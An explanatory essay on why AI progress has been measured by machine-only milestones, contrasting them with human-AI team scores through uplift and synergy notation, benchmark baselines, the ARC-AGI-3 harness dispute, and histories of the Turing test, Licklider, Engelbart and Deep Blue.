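# Why AI progress has been measured by what machines do alone, and what that leaves out

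## What is being compared: the machine, the person, and the two together

Since 1950, researchers and the press have mostly tracked progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by what machines did without human help. That year, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go, in 2016. Companies now present new AI models with tables of test scores that the models earned unaided. These are machine-only milestones, meaning achievements that count as progress only if no human helps the machine during the task.

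Much of the AI in daily use has human help. A programmer asks a model for code and edits the result, and a doctor consults a program's assessment while reading a scan. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task. The team can do better or worse than the machine would alone.

### One task, three scores

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in classifying bird photographs. An AI system working alone got 73% of the pictures right, and people working alone got 81%. People who saw the system's answer for each picture, sometimes with a note on how accurate it was on pictures of that type, got 90%.

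The machine-only score is 73%, the human-only score is 81% and the team score is 90%. Using the system cut people's mistakes from 19 in a hundred to 10. Anyone judging the system by its machine-only score would probably have dismissed it, because ordinary people scored higher without it.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that AI researchers should test such teams more often. Their project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, has a compact notation for the comparison, borrowed from the way economists describe production:

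Y = f(K, L)

Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget, which serves as capital, and L is minutes of human time, which serves as labour. Each AI model has its own function f. The machine-only score is f(K, 0), the human-only score is f(0, L), and the team score is f(K, L). Three differences follow from the team score.

**Uplift = f(K, L) − f(0, L).** Here f(0, L) is the score of a person who has L minutes and no AI. Uplift is how much that score changes when the person gets the AI and still has L minutes, so it measures what the AI adds to the person.

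The human contribution is f(K, L) − f(K, 0), or what the machine and the person achieve together minus what the machine achieves alone.

**Synergy = f(K, L) − max[f(K, 0), f(0, L)].** Compare the team with whichever of its members does better alone.

Uplift minus human contribution equals f(K, 0) − f(0, L), the gap between the two solo scores, so readers cannot calculate human contribution from a study that reports uplift without a machine-only score. Synergy equals the smaller of uplift and human contribution, so it is positive only when both are. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define synergy by the same two conditions, requiring the joint decision to be right more often than the person's and more often than the machine's.

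Two invented cases show how much the differences can diverge. A translator scores 60 alone, a machine scores 70 on the same texts, and the two together score 75. A radiologist scores 74 on a set of scans, a machine scores 90, and the two together score 80.

| | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Uplift | Human contribution | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (measured) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |
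| Translator (invented) | 60 | 70 | 75 | +15 | +5 | +5 |
| Radiologist (invented) | 74 | 90 | 80 | +6 | −10 | −10 |

The translator and the machine score higher together than either does alone. The radiologist scores 6 points higher with the AI than without it, but the two together score 10 points lower than the AI alone. These figures are invented, but the same kind of loss also happened in a real experiment. When the researchers from the bird experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, the team scored lower than the AI alone.

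A person can do better with a machine than alone, even though the two together do worse than the machine alone. Campagner and colleagues offer a way to see how this happens, by sorting decisions according to whether the person, the machine and the final verdict were each right or wrong. Suppose a radiologist and a machine read the same 100 scans. Both are right on 68, both are wrong on 4, only the radiologist is right on 6, and only the machine is right on 22. Alone, the radiologist would be right on 74 scans and the machine on 90. When they agree, the final verdict is their shared answer, so the team's score depends on how the radiologist settles the 28 disagreements. Say the radiologist rightly overrules the machine on 5 of the 6 and rightly accepts its answer on 7 of the 22. The team is then right on 68 + 5 + 7 = 80 scans. That is 10 fewer than the machine alone, because the radiologist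 corrected 5 of its errors but overruled 15 of its correct answers. It is 6 more than the radiologist alone, because the machine's answers led the radiologist to correct 7 errors and abandon 1 correct answer. A radiologist who always knew which answer to trust would have reached 96, so synergy was possible, but this one chose wrongly in 16 of the 28 disagreements.

Which difference matters depends on the decision. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital can't let the machine work alone and get its 90, so it needs to know the uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about any setting where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A hospital that is free to let the machine read alone should look at the human contribution, which in this case supports taking the doctor off the task, at least for accuracy.

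Each score holds only for a given K and L. Pairing a machine with a radiologist who has twenty seconds per scan is different from pairing it with one who has ten minutes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore also recommends reporting marginal values such as ∂f/∂L, the gain from one more minute of human time. A machine-only milestone gives the value of f at L = 0, which doesn't show how steeply performance rises or falls once a person joins in.

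### How a machine-only score misleads about AI in use

A score for the machine alone can understate what people will do with the system, as the 73% for birds did. This error matters most when the use is harmful. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that tests for misuse, such as help with designing biological weapons, are in effect tests of a human-machine team, and that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. A model that cannot finish a dangerous project alone may still help a person past the step where they were stuck.

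A machine's score when tested alone can also overstate the performance a buyer will get. A hospital that bought the radiologist's machine because it scored 90 would get 80, even though the 90 was accurate.

A test may also involve a task that nobody uses AI for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers kept out language and specialist knowledge because they wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, which is a reasonable aim. But the foundation grants, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and a firm choosing software for its accounts department would learn little from the result.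 Exam-style tests also differ from real use, because their questions are complete, while users often ask for something vague and explain what they mean later. Kulveit and colleagues note that most current tests reward confident, definitive answers, so a system gets no credit for asking a good clarifying question.

Machine-only testing is still useful. A driverless car, for example, has to work without a driver. Kulveit and colleagues want far more testing of teams, but they would keep standalone tests for such systems and as a cheap first screen for others. They object that researchers often treat the standalone result as the only one worth having.

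### Benchmarks, baselines and trials

Most machine-only scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Usually a program does the scoring and no human user takes part. A human baseline is the score people get on the same benchmark, and it is the score the machine has to pass. According to Kulveit and colleagues, machine-learning researchers conventionally call a problem "solved" when the best system passes that baseline autonomously.

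The human baseline is often poorly defined. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Practice varies a good deal. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI systems that interpret images and found a human baseline in 49 of them. Only one report stated a time limit for the people tested. In the notation above, the other baselines give a value for f(0, L) without specifying L.

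Even with a careful baseline, "human level" can mean several things, depending on which people are chosen and what is measured. The Decoder reported that the scoring formula for ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine's number of moves with that of the second-best of ten first-time players. In its September 2026 write-up of results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize also compared the model with the median player among those who finished each level, and found that Astra had needed fewer moves on 96% of levels. Humans can solve every game, according to ARC Prize, but OpenAI estimated from the play logs that the average tester would score about 48% under the official formula, because most people take more moves than the second-best player.

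To find out what AI adds to people's performance, researchers run randomised trials, which assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. A benchmark cannot replace such a trial because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states, a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks. The guidelines avoid the word "uplift" on the grounds that it presumes an improvement and that different organisations use it differently. Some mean any gain in human performance, some mean help to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI has applied the word to gains of one model version over another. The formula above does not presume an improvement, and uplift can be negative. Using the formula does require a clear account of what the person without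 AI had to work with, which in studies of misuse usually includes the internet.

Trials that compare people with and without AI usually don't test the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to gather 1,955 such comparisons for generative AI from 420 papers. Only 171 included a score for the AI alone. For the rest, nobody can calculate the human contribution or the synergy. Benchmark builders usually leave out the team, so studies that score the person, the machine and the two together are scarce.

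### What counts as "alone"

L = 0 is closer to a rule about what to count than to the plain fact about a test that the notation suggests. People write the text that a model learns from, build the software around it, word its instructions and decide which of its attempts to publish. A score is treated as machine-only when the rules of the test don't count any of this work.

This question led to an unusually public argument about ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. A language model cannot play a game without a harness, the software that passes it each screen, relays its moves and determines what it can remember. The foundation's official harness was deliberately plain and the same for every company. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages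 once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old messages, as its own products do, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model.

ARC Prize now reports two results for a model, one with its standard harness and one with memory features designed by the model's maker. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features, 34 points more than at full effort in the standard harness. Many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness.

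Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, and no person touched the controls in either case. They differ in whether the machine includes the work OpenAI's engineers did on the model's memory. The foundation has also shown how much human help the rule can allow. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes the foundation's own entry from April 2026, the "Human Intelligence Harness", whose software has as much human know-how as possible built in. It scored 95.3% on the public games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the leading AI systems below 1% as of March. L was zero for the harness too, because people had done all their work beforehand. ARC Prize sensibly lists the entry apart from its verified model scores, but that is a choice about what to count as the machine, as is its policy of turning off code execution and web search by default in testing.

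A figure that seems to measure the machine alone can also include human work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes data on the longest tasks its models complete in real use. These data describe what people and models did together because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the users picked tasks that suited the AI, corrected its output, solved parts of the problem themselves and guided the AI through the rest.

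The field could have scored the machine, the person, or the two together, and it settled on the machine. Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes this to a tradition of thought that goes back to Turing's test, and to the expense of studies with people, which also take longer and are harder to repeat. The historical record should show how much each explanation accounts for. Machine-only milestones may or may not have hidden much that people with AI could already do. This matters because companies and governments now use test scores to judge how dangerous a model is, and scores earned without a person may have misled them about what a person could do with the model.

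## 1950 to 1968: testing the machine, or helping the person who uses it

In 1950 Turing asked whether a machine could think, and testing a machine with a human helper could not have answered that. Ten years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider asked how he spent his working day and whether a computer could save him some of that time. By the 1960s each question had a research programme, but only Turing's came with a way to measure progress.

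### The machine as a competitor

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man, which makes the game a competition between a man and a machine.

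Typed answers hide voices and appearances, which Turing considered irrelevant to intellect. They would also hide a human helper, and the result would mean nothing if the interrogator were talking partly to a person. The test therefore needs a rule against human help. Turing included this rule in his conditions for what counts as a machine, which had to exclude "men born in the usual manner".

The game produces a score for the machine. Turing suggested using many interrogators and recording how often they were right. If they pick wrongly in 40 games out of 100 when a man plays A, a machine that also fools them 40 times has matched the man. Turing's famous forecast leaves out this comparison. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after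 five minutes, but he never called this a pass mark.

The number also depends on the judge. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces this idea to a 1948 report in which Turing held that people see little intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. He later wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

The 1948 report also describes an earlier version of the game, played with chess moves instead of conversation. The machine was a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person works through by hand. A rather poor player in a separate room plays against either another poor player or the operator of the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a rougher form of this experiment. The operator did all of the machine's computing, but the moves counted as the machine's because the rules left him no choices.

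The 1950 game rewards a machine for resembling a person, even when that makes it less useful to someone who wants its help. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing expected a machine to make mistakes like this on purpose, because accurate arithmetic would give it away.

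Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a man does. He called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the imitation game well. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favour, but a machine that plays badly may still be able to think.

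Five years later, four researchers planned the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", an aim some economists now object to.

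Each of the four attached a research plan. Claude Shannon planned to study reliable computing with unreliable parts, and simple models of a brain and its environment. Marvin Minsky wanted a machine that would test actions on an internal model of its surroundings before taking them. Nathaniel Rochester wanted to get originality from a machine, and John McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. People appear in these plans as programmers and as brains to imitate, but not as users working on a problem with the machine.

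The proposal contained no contest or test. A mailing list sent after the summer came closer to a test, since it defined the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human ...". At the workshop, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove elementary theorems in logic. Attendees agreed that it was a remarkable achievement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artificial Intelligence*.

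### Help for the person doing the work

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described trying to record what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that "about 85 per cent" of his thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that made the answer obvious as soon as he had finished them. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then took a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. To his embarrassment, he also found that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

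Licklider admitted that his informal log was weak evidence about anyone else. Taken at face value, though, it implies that a machine could help a great deal without doing any of the thinking. If a computer had done all his preparation instantly, he could have done the same thinking in 15% of the time, or six to seven times as much in a day. The same computer would have scored zero if tested alone, because it would have had no question to work on.

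In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. He distinguished this from the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, in which engineers had aimed at full automation, fallen short and left people with whatever the machine could not do.

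Computers in 1960 were poorly suited to this plan. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer, but by then the battle is over. A computer that responded at once would be too expensive for one person, so Licklider looked to time-sharing, in which one machine switches rapidly between many users.

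To avoid an argument, Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. But he expected "a fairly long interim" first, in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

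This concession was larger than necessary. A machine that outperforms a person may still do better with that person than alone, like the translator's machine in the earlier example. Machines could therefore surpass people at most mental tasks without ending the interim, which would last until people no longer improved the results.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, argued for studying a person together with the language, tools and methods they have been trained to use, instead of studying the person or the machine separately. He called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". If a better tool led to better thinking, he attributed the greater intelligence to the whole system, not to the person or the tool.

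Engelbart's main example was an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages out of old drafts. With it, a writer could put down thoughts in any order, rearrange them easily and so handle a more complicated argument. He expected this one small improvement to change many of the larger tasks that depended on it, and a test of the typewriter alone would not have shown those changes.

Engelbart also tried the reverse, making a tool worse to see how this affected its user. His group tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and to writing with an ordinary pencil. The brick made them slower and less precise. When they hurried, they had to write larger, and writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart speculated that if every pencil in history had been that heavy, people would have kept fewer records and written fewer long arguments. The trial's own results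 were unsurprising, but its design was sound because it kept the person the same and changed the tool, as a measurement of uplift must.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed a conference in San Francisco what his group had built since. About 1,000 computer professionals watched the 90-minute demonstration, which was the first public showing of the computer mouse, according to *The Demo*, an account on the website devoted to his work. In the transcript, *1968 Demo* (Engelbart, 1968), he makes a shopping list on a screen, moves the carrots and bananas under "produce" and hides everything except the headings. He then brings up a map of his route home and points at the library to see what he has to do there. These were early forms of on-screen editing and hypertext, which lets a reader jump from one piece of text to another.

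### Why only one programme had winners

Engelbart opened by asking the audience to imagine having such a computer all day at the office: "how much value could you derive from that?" He answered with a demonstration and gave no figure. His group of about 17 people tested the system they were designing by doing their own daily work on it, and he described no comparison group working without it. This was a sensible way to improve a tool, but outsiders could not learn from it how much the tool helped.

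The other programme's results were much easier to report. Anyone who knows logic can check a proof, and anyone can count an interrogator's mistakes. Even Licklider described the state of AI by comparing it with people, remarking that a program for proving geometry theorems worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar errors. He had only "preliminary analyses" of the partnership, which indicated that it would be much more effective than a person alone, but he put no number on this predicted uplift.

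Both men anticipated some of the difficulty of measuring how much a computer helps its user. Licklider warned that the contributions of person and computer would often blend too completely to separate neatly. If both recall relevant precedents and the computer then recommends what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to say whose decision it was. Engelbart wrote that no existing theory was adequate for evaluating a whole system of person and tools, and called for experiments. Measurement is still possible despite these problems, because an experimenter can compare people's results with and without the computer without deciding who had which idea. But such a trial needs many people, time to train them and a task that suits both conditions, whereas a program can prove a theorem in front of an audience in one afternoon.

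The definition of the field mattered too. If AI means behaviour that people would call intelligent in a human, a computer mouse doesn't qualify, however much it helps its user. It might have qualified in Engelbart's terms, since he wrote that the development of "artificial intelligence" had in a sense been going on for centuries, through improvements in language, tools and methods. Researchers had good reason not to adopt this broader meaning, because it would make even the pencil an advance in AI. The narrower definition works well enough for pencils and mice, but it becomes a problem when the tool is itself an AI system, because people also want to know how much the system helps its user.

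### One office paid for both

Researchers working on artificial intelligence and those trying to make computers more helpful to people had overlapping interests. Licklider, who belonged to the second group, also counted himself among the "enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", and he hoped that problem-solving programs would one day let people give computers goals instead of step-by-step instructions. The Dartmouth mailing list included a researcher at Engelbart's institute and W. Ross Ashby, whom Engelbart credited with the term "intelligence amplifier". Being on the list shows only interest, but the two groups evidently knew of each other's work.

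Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, instead draws the important division between Licklider, who wanted a teammate, and Engelbart, who wanted a tool. Licklider did write of thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, but Tong goes too far in calling the partners "co-equal". Licklider left the goals and the final judgement to people, at least in the early years, and expected the computer to be clearly secondary at diagnosis and at recognising what was relevant.

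The best evidence against a division into two camps is that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded both kinds of work. On 1 October 1962 it put Licklider in charge of its computing office with $10 million a year, according to History of Information's *Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office*. Eight of the first nine organisations that the office funded in 1963 had links to time-sharing, according to Kita (2003) in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*. ARPA also paid for AI, and its support for McCarthy's AI laboratory at Stanford dates from June 1963, according to KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, a chapter of an online course. In the film of the 1968 demonstration, *Doug's 1968 Demo*, Engelbart and English (1968) listed ARPA as a sponsor alongside NASA and an Air Force research centre.

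The two programmes may have competed for money even though they shared a funder. But interactive computing was generously funded from the start by an office whose first director had argued for it in writing, so a shortage of money can't explain why so few people counted its results as progress in AI. The definition of the field and the difficulty of measuring a person and a machine as a team explain this better.

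## 1950 to 1997: computer chess as the measure of progress

Licklider and Engelbart could not say how much a computer improved its user's work. Researchers who wanted a machine to compete with people could measure progress more easily, because chess players had already worked out how to rate a player's strength numerically. From 1950 to 1997, chess was the best-known measure of progress in AI, and it measured machines playing without help.

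### Why researchers chose chess

In 1950 Claude Shannon, who later co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. The historian Ensmenger (2011) quotes his reasons for choosing the game in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* Its moves and goal were "sharply defined", and it was neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily. People also believed that chess required thinking, so a program that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking".

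That argument drew on the prestige of chess. Herbert Simon thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Garry Kasparov still reasoned this way in 1989. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that he said a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible. A computer beat him in 1997, though it could not read books or write plays.

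Checkers and Go also have complete rules and clear winners. Ensmenger attributes the choice of chess to what its players had developed: a notation that turned games into data, libraries of recorded openings and endings, and a calendar of tournaments. Many early programmers played chess, and employers looking for programmers advertised for chess players. Chess players also had ratings.

### The Elo rating

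The US Chess Federation had adopted the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo by the 1960s. The difference between two players' ratings, R, gives player A's expected score against player B, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Suppose a champion rated 2,800 plays a program rated 2,600. The exponent is (2,600 − 2,800) / 400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.32, so the champion's expected score is 1 / 1.32, or 0.76 points a game. Over six games, the champion is expected to score about 4.6 points and the program 1.4. If the program scores 3, its rating rises because it did better than expected.

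The formula works the same way for people and programs, so researchers could put both on one scale. It also assumes that each rating belongs to a single player. Tournament players may not take advice during a game, and programs that entered tournaments earned their ratings under much the same rule. Ratings therefore gave researchers human-only and machine-only scores, but nobody was rating teams.

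*Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's written before IBM had finished Deep Blue, showed how useful the rating scale could be. The best programs had gained about 40 points a year for 20 years, while the best people had gained about 2. If both trends continued in straight lines, they would meet in 1997 at about 2,820, which was Kasparov's rating just before that year's match. Expert judgement was less accurate. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist McDermott (1997) admitted telling his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. *Computer Chess* itself speculated that IBM's new hardware might win as early as 1994.

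Dr. Dobb's also pointed out that speech, language, robotics and common-sense reasoning had no comparable scale. Researchers in those areas could not graph their progress in the same way.

### What tournaments rewarded

Shannon described two ways to program a computer for chess. A "Type A" program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a "Type B" program examines only a few promising moves. He expected Type A programs to be slow and weak, and preferred Type B because it was closer to how people play.

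Type A programs use a procedure called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to some depth, then scores the final positions, for example by counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose White has two possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and positive scores favour White. Black's replies lead to +1 or 0 after the first move, and to −5 or +6 after the second. Black would choose 0 in the first case and −5 in the second, so White should play the first move, even though the second could lead to +6.

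Programmers soon found a shortcut, alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has calculated that the first move is worth 0 and that one of Black's replies to the second is worth −5, it can skip Black's other reply, because White will not play the second move anyway. A player has about 38 legal moves on an average turn, so without pruning, examining every sequence of 12 turns at Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second would take more than 1,400 years. According to the Computer History Museum, pruning could cut the effective number of choices per turn from 38 to about 6. The same search would then take 11 seconds.

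Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon used alpha-beta pruning in their 1958 chess program, but they also wanted a program to find good moves for the right reasons. They valued computer chess as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. That prediction was much easier to check than whether a program chose its moves for humanlike reasons, which tournaments did not score.

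Regular tournaments for programs began in 1970 with the United States Computer Chess Championship, which had six entrants. According to ChessBase, its organisers wanted publicity and support for research as well as a benchmark of progress. Programs from Northwestern University dominated the event in the 1970s. Ensmenger writes that after their early victories with minimax and alpha-beta pruning, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective Type B approach. They did so because selective programs sometimes discarded the best move when it looked bad, and because a full search got stronger with every faster computer, even if nobody improved the software.

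In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The prize also included smaller awards for earlier steps. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University won $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The prize rewarded programs for beating people, so a program that made an average player as good as a grandmaster would not have qualified, though it would have been a remarkable invention.

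IBM hired two of Deep Thought's builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, in 1989. Their new machine, Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to Kasparov by 4–2 in February 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. The IBM team collected the $100,000 that summer.

The 1997 result was weaker evidence of Deep Blue's strength than the headlines implied. By Elo's formula, its score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating 58 points above Kasparov's, but it would have been 58 points below his if Kasparov had won the last game. In their eyewitness report, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game when he could have drawn it, which would have tied the match. But computers' ratings were clearly rising, and a win for Kasparov would probably have delayed the milestone by only a few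 years.

### Racing fruit flies

AI researchers liked to call chess the *Drosophila* of their field, a simple case from which they could learn about intelligence in general. Geneticists learned much of what they know about inheritance from *Drosophila*, the common fruit fly, which is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, credited the phrase to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who may have used it to answer physicists' complaints that a chess match was taking up their computer time.

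Ensmenger takes the fruit fly comparison further than AI researchers did. Historians of biology have shown that choosing the fruit fly influenced which questions geneticists asked. The fly suited the study of how traits pass from parents to offspring, and that subject flourished while embryology was neglected. He argues that chess had a similar effect on AI. Minimax was easy to program and adjust, and it produced measurable improvement every year. Researchers therefore put their effort into deeper search, which taught them a great deal about winning at chess but much less about thought.

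In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud over positions from real games. Masters and grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but they went straight to the better moves, apparently because they knew more about chess. A program that examined 200 million positions a second and rejected nearly all of them worked so differently that its method could not explain how the masters chose their moves.

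John McCarthy had helped to start computer chess in the United States, but by 1997 he was unhappy with the outcome. A month after the match, his *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) compared the field to what genetics would be if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He named three methods that people used and tournament programs did not. People discard most moves without examining them. When a move has failed in one position, they expect it to fail in similar ones, whereas the programs of 1997 rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide the board into regions and analyse each one more or less separately. He thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as they play ordinary chess, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

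IBM's engineers would have accepted part of this criticism. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the team, told an interviewer in 1996 that "This chess project is not AI" (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Scientific American). He said its purpose was to learn how to make many processors work together on a hard problem. IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, credits the machine with later advances in financial modelling, data mining and drug development. But IBM has an interest in that account, and does not separate what came from chess from what its other supercomputer work would have produced anyway. The Computer History Museum makes a stronger case by pointing to search, which programmers now use in route-finding, databases and many other applications. But A*, the search method behind many route-finding programs, came from a robot project, not chess.

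Ensmenger's claim that chess distracted AI as a whole also needs qualifying. In the 1980s many researchers were building "expert systems", which applied rules collected from human specialists, and the Computer History Museum judges that chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the wider field by 1997. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that tournaments decided what kind of chess program people built. The public also kept treating chess as the test of AI progress after most researchers had moved on to other problems.

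Neither Ensmenger nor McCarthy objected mainly to machines playing without people. McCarthy's remedy was tournaments with strict limits on computing, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, which would still have produced machine-only scores. He did add, in one sentence, that tournaments in which players used computers to check their ideas would be collaboration as well as competition. Players began holding such games in 1998.

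### The people behind Deep Blue

In August 1996 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined IBM's team full-time. He played position after position against Deep Blue and filled notebooks with its weaknesses. One weakness, according to the *New York Times* article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), was that when Deep Blue could exchange pawns to clear a column for its rook, it always did so too early. Benjamin saw that the rook was already well placed before the column was open, and that the program should count this in its favor. The programmer Joe Hoane turned such observations into code. For the last two months, three more grandmasters worked on openings.

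Deep Blue also had an opening book (a prepared list of positions with recommended moves) and a larger file that summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. In the second game of the rematch, the one that shook Kasparov, Deep Blue played its first 17 moves from these sources without searching. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list the grandmaster games among the reasons for the victory, along with the chips and the search.

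People could also intervene during the match. Yergin (2005), in *A Blast from the past*, reposted the rules of the rematch on a computer-chess forum. An IBM operator sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and made Deep Blue's moves on the board. The operator could offer a draw, accept one or resign, "with or without consulting Deep Blue". IBM could replace any hardware or software during play, as long as it was not Kasparov's turn to move.

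The 1996 match had a similar rule on draws. Kasparov offered a draw at move 23 of the fifth game. The program could not accept draws, so its team had to decide. They refused, and Kasparov won the game. This human decision lost Deep Blue half a point, but the published result was still Kasparov against the machine.

The rules of the rematch did not mention changes between games. Two days after the match ended, Michael Gherrity, a computer scientist who worked for the US Navy, objected to reports that a machine had won. In *DB Tweaking Between Games*, Gherrity (1997) wrote that Kasparov had lost to the Deep Blue team. He argued that if people had noticed a weakness after one game and fixed it before the next, people had done the learning. He wanted IBM to announce whether this had happened. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, states that IBM's team did reprogram the machine between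 games and calls the format "machine and humans, versus a human". Kasparov is not a neutral witness, but the rules allowed such changes. Campbell said that the team could have patched holes in the program between games of the 1996 match but had chosen not to.

Kasparov also had a grandmaster and a computer adviser working with him, and they had their own chess program for analysis. The loss was still seen as Kasparov's rather than his team's, because chess players treat preparation as part of a player's strength. Likewise, the work of IBM's grandmasters and programmers counted as Deep Blue's preparation, and the machine got the credit because it chose the moves.

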